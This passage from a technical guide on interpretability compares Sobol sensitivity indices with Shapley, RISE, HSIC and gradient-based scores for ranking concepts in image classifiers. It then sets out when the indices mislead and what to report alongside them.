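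HSIC and RISE can both miss interactions between concepts. Suppose two independent on-off masks, each 1 half the time, give the logit Y = (2m₁ − 1)(2m₂ − 1), which is 1 if the masks match and −1 if they differ. Whatever the value of either mask, the logit is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so HSIC is zero for both concepts and RISE gives them the same score as a concept with no effect. Their total Sobol indices are both 1.

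### Adding a sign to the Sobol index

In their 2021 work on image regions, Fel and colleagues proposed a signed index that combines the total index with occlusion:

signed STᵢ = STᵢ × sign(Y with everything present − Y without *i*).

This takes one extra run for the intact input and one for each region. For the three contributions above, it gives 0.64, 0.07 and −0.29, which puts the concepts in the best order for deletion.

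The results on real networks were mixed. The pointing game tests whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the named object. On difficult images from the Pascal VOC collection, the sign raised accuracy from 75.3% to 82.4% for the network VGG16 but lowered it from 80.2% to 73.0% for ResNet50. On a second collection, COCO, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The deletion test on 2,000 ImageNet pictures gave these scores, where lower is better:

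| Score | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Signed Sobol index | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Gradient times input | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |

Adding the sign made the Sobol ranking worse on all four networks. A likely reason is that removing one small region often barely changes the output, so the sign is partly noise, and a wrong sign moves an important region to the bottom of the ranking. Fel and colleagues recommend the plain index for images with one object and the signed index for images with several labelled objects, where masking a different object may cause most of the variance. The ResNet50 result on Pascal VOC does not fit that advice.

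For an LSTM classifier of film reviews, adding a sign to the Sobol index improved its word-deletion score from 0.523 to 0.461 (lower is better), but occlusion alone scored 0.440. There seems to be no published test of the signed index on concepts.

The table also shows that integrated gradients did better than the total Sobol index on three of the four networks and almost as well on the fourth. The comparison is not quite even, because the gradient methods scored single pixels while the Sobol index scored 121 larger regions.

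An analyst can also get the sign of a concept's effect from the runs already made for the Sobol index. If the logit tends to rise with mask *i* across the rows of A and B, the concept's average effect is positive. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends pairing Sobol indices with plots that show direction. For concepts, a plot of the mean logit against the mask would show the direction of the effect and whether it changes partway.

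### Shapley values and Shapley effects

The Shapley value divides the *logit* among the concepts and shows whether each one raises or lowers it. The Shapley effect, despite its similar name, divides the *variance* of the logit and has no sign.

An exact Shapley value requires the logit for every combination of concepts, about 34 million runs for 25 concepts. The usual approximation is to sample random orders and add the concepts one at a time in each. For 25 concepts, 32 random orders take 770 runs, nearly as many as the 832 needed for total Sobol indices with N = 32.

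ConceptSHAP, an established method, applies Shapley values to concepts. As *LIBERTy* (2026) explains, it measures how much each concept contributes to the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset, so it cannot explain a single image. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Sobol indices for one logit.

Owen proposed Shapley effects in 2014. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes them as an input's own Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. With independent masks, an interaction between two concepts gives half of its variance to each, and an interaction among three gives a third to each. For the chainsaw with uniform masks:

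| Concept | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Blade | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Engine | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| **Sum** | **0.90** | **1.00** | **1.10** |

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, so an analyst can show them in a pie chart. According to *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), they take a lot of computation because their definition sums over an exponential number of subsets. Sampling random orders of the inputs reduces the computation, but each step requires estimating a variance instead of a single logit.

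For concepts, the standard Sobol design often makes this unnecessary. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out that the first-order and total indices are lower and upper bounds on the Shapley effect. With independent masks, the upper bound tightens to (Sᵢ + STᵢ)/2, because every interaction involves at least two concepts and each concept therefore receives at most half of its interaction variance. If the two indices are 0.20 and 0.24, the Shapley effect is between 0.20 and 0.22. When only pairs interact, as in the chainsaw example, the Shapley effect equals this upper bound. Unlike ordinary Sobol indices, Shapley effects remain usable when the inputs are correlated.

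### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared the Sobol index with two other importance scores on the same set of concepts. They built image classifiers in which the logit is an exact sum of concept contributions at any layer, with weights that depend on the image. Using 400 ImageNet images, they deleted concepts in three separate orders, ranked by contribution, by plain gradient and by Sobol index. Deleting by contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy much faster than the other two orders, especially at earlier layers.

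The comparison put the Sobol index at a disadvantage. The dictionaries contained 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, so the team could use only four designs, which still took more than 32,000 runs per image.

Most of those runs were avoidable. In the last block of their ResNet-50, at most 16 concepts are active at each position, so with the usual 7 × 7 grid, at most 784 of the 16,384 concepts can be active in one image. Skipping the inactive concepts would have allowed about 80 designs for the same number of runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence against running the standard design on a large dictionary than against using variance to measure importance. It also supports using exact contributions wherever the network provides them.

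Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, tested scores for how much concepts at one intermediate layer of a ResNet50 contribute to a chosen concept at a later one. They deleted or inserted concepts at the earlier layer and measured how strongly the later concept appeared. Over 100 images, integrated gradients did better on both tests than gradient times input, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers. They did not test the Sobol index. In some insertion tests, restoring only the concepts with positive scores produced a stronger response than restoring all of them, and an unsigned score such as the Sobol index can't identify those concepts.

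Agreement between scores does not show that they are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored 116 sparse-autoencoder features of the language model GPT-2 Small for film-review sentiment. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effect of strengthening each feature. Part of this gap may arise because the scores explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the team measured the effects on the language model's own output.

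The choice of replacement for a removed component can affect the results as much as the choice of score. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) applied a Sobol-style index to whole blocks of GPT-2 Small instead of concepts. They replaced a block's output with its output for another prompt and, separately, with zero. On factual questions, their method ranked an early block first out of 24, while ordinary zeroing ranked it ninth and a gradient-based method ranked it thirteenth. With the same variance formula, the index for that block was 2.3 times as high when the replacement came from another prompt as when it was zero. An analyst who changes both the score and the replacement cannot tell which one changed the ranking.

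### Which score to use

The table gives approximate costs for one image with 25 active concepts, counting a gradient as three model runs.

| Score | Model runs | Sign | How it treats interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times coefficient | 3 | Yes | Only through the slope at the intact image |
| Occlusion | 26 | Yes | Only with the other concepts present |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 90 | Yes | Divides them among the concepts |
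| RISE | *N*, for any number of concepts | After subtracting the mean | Averages over them |
| HSIC | *N*, for any number of concepts | No | Detects some of them |
| Shapley value, 32 orders | 770 | Yes | Divides them equally |
| Total Sobol index, N = 32 | 832 | No | Counts each in full for every concept involved |
| Bounds on Shapley effects, N = 32 | 864 | No | Divides them equally |

At the penultimate layer, the contributions cᵢ are the sensible choice because they are exact and keep their signs. An analyst who needs shares of variance can calculate the Sobol indices from them.

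At earlier layers, integrated gradients is a good default for ranking the concepts that support a class. It takes about a tenth as much computation as the Sobol index and has done well on both image regions and concepts. However, it requires access to gradients, and it follows only one path from no concepts to all of them, so it can miss effects that occur only in combinations off that path.

Occlusion is best for finding out what would happen if one particular concept were removed, because it measures this directly. It also did better than the Sobol index on film reviews. The analyst should also remove a few groups of related concepts together, since a score near zero may mean that the network can rely on another concept instead.

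The total Sobol index is worth computing when the analyst expects redundancy or interactions and wants to know which concepts matter across many combinations. It also works without gradients. The number of active concepts should be small enough for a stable estimate, and a separate measure of direction should accompany the result. If readers need shares that add up to 100%, the bounds on the Shapley effects suit this purpose better than the total indices.

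RISE and HSIC suit cases where thousands of concepts are active, gradients are unavailable, and average effects are enough. RISE may still need many runs, since its rankings of image regions took more runs to stabilize than the Sobol rankings did. An analyst who has no gradients but wants signed scores that add up to the change in the logit can use sampled Shapley values.

If two scores rank two concepts differently, the four model runs used to compute the signed measure Δᵢⱼ show whether the difference comes from redundancy, a negative effect or another interaction between the concepts.

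## When the indices mislead and how to notice

Sobol indices can mislead even an analyst who chooses the right score and runs enough designs. The cause may be the random masks, the dictionary or the division by the total variance. Most of these problems can be detected with little extra computation.

### Concepts that occur together

In photographs, a chainsaw's blade and engine nearly always appear together. Independent on-off masks keep one and remove the other in half of all rows, so the indices partly measure how the network responds to one part without the other, which its training images may rarely show.

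Suppose instead that the masks matched how often the concepts appear together in the photographs. The blade and the engine each appear in half of the photographs, and 90% of the photographs contain either both or neither. The trunk is still independent of the other two, and the logit is still Y = 2m₁ + 4m₂m₃.

| | Trunk, independent masks | Blade or engine, independent masks | Trunk, dependent masks | Blade or engine, dependent masks |
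|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Total index | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The blade's first-order index rises because a picture with a blade almost certainly has an engine too, so the blade's mask also predicts the engine's effect. The blade's total index falls because its mask rarely varies once the engine's mask is fixed. The total index ends up below the first-order index, which is impossible when the masks are independent. The first-order indices now add up to about 1.5 and the total indices to about 0.5.

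When inputs are correlated, the terms of the Hoeffding decomposition are no longer orthogonal. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) notes that the decomposition is then no longer unique, and that Sobol indices no longer clearly identify where the variability comes from.

One response is to generalise the decomposition, as *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) does by requiring each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller subsets of its inputs. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, proved that a unique decomposition exists under two fairly mild conditions: no group of inputs may exactly determine another, and the remaining statistical dependence must not be too strong. Each term's contribution is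 then its own variance (the structural part) plus its covariance with other terms (the correlative part).

The correlative part can be negative. Suppose two on-off concepts contribute 3 and −1 to a logit, each is present half the time, and their masks have a correlation of 0.8. The structural parts are 2.25 and 0.25, and each correlative part is −0.6. The total variance is 1.3, so the two shares are 127% and −27%.

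Shapley effects are never negative, but they can be positive for a concept that the network doesn't use. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* works through a model whose output equals one of two normally distributed inputs with correlation ρ. The unused input has a total index of 0 but a first-order index of ρ² and a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. If the logit equaled the input for a dog's head, and grass were the unused input with a correlation of 0.8, grass would have a Shapley effect of 0.32.

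Conditional sampling holds some concepts fixed and draws the others from images in which the fixed concepts have similar coefficients. The combinations are realistic, but a concept the network doesn't use can still get a nonzero index because it tends to occur with one the network does use.

The main argument for independent masks is that dropping a feature is an intervention, so its replacement values should not depend on the features that remain. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional replacement values depends on the question being asked. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values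 also gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues set loan applicants' features to their averages in order of importance. Following the ranking from independent replacement lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional ranking. The conditional ranking was better at finding the 40 of 1,000 genes that determined a simulated drug response. In that case, the aim was to learn about the data rather than one particular model.

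A concept's index is normally meant to describe the network, so independent masks are the right default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, so it is worth stating which one produced a score.

The analyst can correlate the concepts' coefficients across images to see whether dependence between concepts matters. They can also estimate the first-order index from the coefficients and logits of real images, without masks, using the nearest-neighbour method of Chatterjee and colleagues. If a concept has a high index in this test but a total index near zero under independent masks, the network probably uses something that occurs with the concept rather than the concept itself.

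If two concepts almost always occur together, the analyst can give them one shared mask, but they then no longer have separate scores. With on-off masks, the blade and engine together have an index of 0.80 and the trunk has 0.20, and no row contains a blade without an engine.

### Activations unlike any real ones

Masking can also produce activations that no real image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with real activations that fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining one coordinate from one activation with the other coordinate from another can give a point as far as 1.41*r* from the centre. They also found divergent activations in practice with three common methods, including rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder.

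The analyst can measure the problem by comparing masked activations with real ones at the same layer, for example by computing the distance to the *k*-th nearest real activation. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a version that compares only directions, with *k* = 3 for ImageNet networks and a random 1% of the training set as the reference. Euclidean distance is better for masks. If every mask is ½, the masked activations shrink by half but keep their direction, so a comparison of directions would miss the change.

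Another measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *TrustMix* (2026) defines as

D(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean of the real activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. It takes account of which combinations are normal. Suppose that blade and engine coefficients each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image one standard deviation above the mean on both has a D of 1.05. An image one above on the blade and one below on the engine has a D of 20, although it is just as far from the mean in the ordinary sense.

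Inverting Σ requires more images than activations, so the last layer of ResNet50 needs more than 2,048 images. With fewer, the analyst can compute D from the concept coefficients instead, but this misses anything outside the dictionary. In deeper networks, *TrustMix* reports a better signal from intermediate layers than from the last layer alone. An analyst can similarly follow the masked activations through several layers of the upper part.

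A distance is informative only next to a baseline. Grant and colleagues use the distance between natural activations and other natural activations. For concepts, it helps to compute the distance for three sets:

- real images that were not part of the reference set
- the same images rebuilt with every mask at 1
- the same images with random masks

The dictionary causes the increase in distance when activations are rebuilt, and the masks cause any further increase. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues measured how far rebuilt activations lie from the closest real ones. For ResNet50, the score was 0.29 for both non-negative matrix factorisation and k-means, and 0.36 for PCA. There seem to be no published distances for activations under Sobol masks.

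Grant and colleagues show that a large distance does not undermine a claim about the output if the change lies in directions that the later layers ignore. It also doesn't matter at the penultimate layer, where a concept's contribution is the same however unusual the activation is. But at earlier layers, an unusual activation can switch on units that stay inactive for real images. The indices may then measure effects that never occur in normal use, even if the output looks plausible.

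Repeating the analysis with milder masks, for example with values between 0.5 and 1, is also a useful check here because it keeps the activations closer to real ones. Discarding the rows whose activations are farthest from real ones would be a mistake, because the masks in the remaining rows would no longer be independent.

### One concept split in two

The indices also depend on how the dictionary divides up concepts. Suppose two concepts each contribute 3 to an additive logit, so each has an index of 0.50. Another factorisation might split the second concept into two halves, such as the tip and the base of the blade, that contribute 1.5 each.

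| | First concept | Second concept | Total for the second concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two halves | 0.67 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Ten equal parts | 0.91 | 0.009 each | 0.09 |

The network and the image are the same in every row. The second concept loses importance because its parts have independent masks, which rarely remove all of them at once. Their effects partly average out, so the logit varies less than it would if the parts were masked together.

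A split concept usually shows up as two concepts with similar example crops, similar directions or coefficients that rise and fall together. Running the factorisation with several values of *r* is another check. If a leading concept falls in the ranking when *r* increases, and several similar concepts appear lower down, the change probably comes from the dictionary.

The remedy is again a shared mask, which restores the index of 0.50. Computing a group index from the existing runs does not help, because the halves do not interact and their group index is therefore the sum of their separate indices, 0.33. Scores that add up, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, avoid the problem in this example because the two halves together contribute 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, as before.

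There is no single correct number of concepts. *FACE* tested dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts. On ImageNet and COCO, deletion and insertion scores improved sharply up to 25 concepts and little after that, which is a reasonable basis for choosing 25. But the importance scores also became more concentrated in a few concepts as the dictionary grew, so an index from a dictionary of 10 is not comparable with one from a dictionary of 50.

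### An output that barely moves

Dividing by the total variance hides how large that variance was. Compare two additive logits:

Y = 3m₁ + m₂ and Y = 0.03m₁ + 0.01m₂

Two logits can both have Sobol indices of 0.90 and 0.10 for their two concepts even if, with uniform masks, the first logit has a standard deviation of 0.91 and the second only 0.009. A bar chart of the indices would look the same for both, but if the predicted class leads the next one by 5, neither concept in the second case matters much to the prediction. For the same reason, an index of 0.40 in one image doesn't imply a larger effect than an index of 0.20 in another.

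If the logit does not move at all, software may return an error or a meaningless number.

Rounding can distort the indices before that point. Many networks run with 16-bit numbers, and in the common half-precision format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are about 0.016 apart. If a logit near 20 had a true standard deviation of 0.009, its measured variation would be largely rounding error, and its indices would largely reflect that error. Running the upper part of the network with 32-bit numbers reduces the spacing to about 0.000002.

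The remedy is to report the standard deviation of *Y* beside the indices, along with the logits for the intact image and for the image with every concept removed. This takes no extra runs, because the standard design already computes the variance. Multiplying an index by the variance gives its numerator, which can be compared between images if the output and the masks are the same.

### What the concepts leave out

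No concept gets credit for the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild, and that part can be large. Fel and colleagues report that non-negative matrix factorisation at the last layer has a relative error of 0.57 for ResNet50, 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2. If these are ratios of lengths, the missing part accounts for 32%, 40% and 56% of the squared length of the activations.

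The dictionary can miss a different share of the prediction than of the activations. In the St Bernard example, the image with activations (4, 3, 4) has a logit of 13 under the weights 1, −1 and 3. The activations rebuilt from the dog's head and grass give only 10.9, so the dictionary misses 16% of the logit but 13% of the activations by length. The indices are still 1 for the dog's head and 0 for grass, so they don't show that anything is missing.

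The results for *FACE* show that reconstruction error can be a poor predictor of the change in the output. *FACE* measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The figures below are for ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

| Dictionary | Mean squared rebuilding error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
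| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error changed the predictions most, so a small error does not show that the predictions are preserved. Checking the predicted label is not enough either, because for English springers, CRAFT and ICE kept the correct label but shifted the probabilities considerably.

If the logits before and after rebuilding differ noticeably, the analyst can give the missing part its own mask, as if it were an extra concept, instead of adding it back as a constant:

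ã = m₁u₁v₁ + … + mᵣuᵣvᵣ + mₑe

Here *e*, the missing part, is the original activation minus the rebuilt one. In the St Bernard example, the dog's head and the missing part contribute 10.9 and 2.1 to the logit, so their indices are about 0.96 and 0.04. The second index looks small because the indices square the contributions. The missing part still shows up in the results, and including it requires only one more C table. If it has a high index, the analyst needs a larger dictionary or one that preserves the predictions better, because *e* has no meaning that a person could name.

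### A different dictionary on every run

An index is of limited use if its concept disappears when the analyst repeats the factorisation. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training each sparse autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then paired the directions from different runs to maximise the average cosine similarity. An average of 1 means the dictionaries are identical.

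For a common type of sparse autoencoder on the vision model DINOv2, the score was only about 0.5. The team interprets this as roughly half of the concepts reappearing with a new seed and the rest being new. Moderate changes in every concept would give the same average, so an analyst should look at the individual pairs. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run (similarity 0.58). Older factorisation methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

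The proposed remedy was to require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. The resulting dictionaries agreed much better, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that all the runs had started from the same directions, so the agreement was little evidence that the constraint helped. They repeated the comparison on the language model Pythia-160m with random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between dictionaries was about 0.35 with the constraint and 0.17 without it, so in this test the constraint made agreement worse.

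Cosine similarity can make dictionaries look more alike than they are. If all the activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, the concept directions point that way too. The average similarity between *different* k-means centres was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia-160m. Subtracting the mean activation first brought both to about zero.

Both points apply to non-negative matrix factorisation. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues found it more stable than PCA for ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 (an instability of 0.17 against 0.41) and MobileNetV2 (0.16 against 0.43). Part of this gap may arise because non-negative directions can't point away from each other. Two unrelated directions with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting the mean would make some activations negative, which this factorisation does not allow, so a better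 baseline is the similarity between dictionaries for two unrelated classes.

FACE's factorisation starts from a structured decomposition of the activations, so repeated runs on the same data may agree simply because they share a starting point.

A fair test uses five or ten random starting points and, if possible, different subsets of the images. The analyst matches the concepts across runs and records the range of each one's index. A concept that recurs with an index between 0.35 and 0.42 supports a firm statement. If a concept has no close match in half of the runs, the analyst should not base an explanation on it, even if its confidence interval within one run is narrow.

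### What to report with the indices

Sarpong and Commey argue that importance scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for methods that divide a prediction among its input features. For Sobol indices of concepts, a reader needs the following:

- **Setting:** the network, layer, output score and images, and how the analyst combined the images.
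- **Dictionary:** the method, the number of concepts, the rebuilding error, and the logit before and after rebuilding.
- **Masks:** their distribution, what replaces a removed concept, and any concepts that share a mask.
- **Indices:** first-order and total, with confidence intervals, the number of designs and the direction of each effect.
- **Size:** the standard deviation of the output under the masks, and its value with all concepts present and with none.
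- **Dependence:** the pairs of concepts whose coefficients are strongly correlated in real images.
- **Realism:** the distance of the masked activations from real ones, next to the same distance for unseen real images.
- **Stability:** how well each concept matches its counterparts from other starting points, and the range of its index across those runs.
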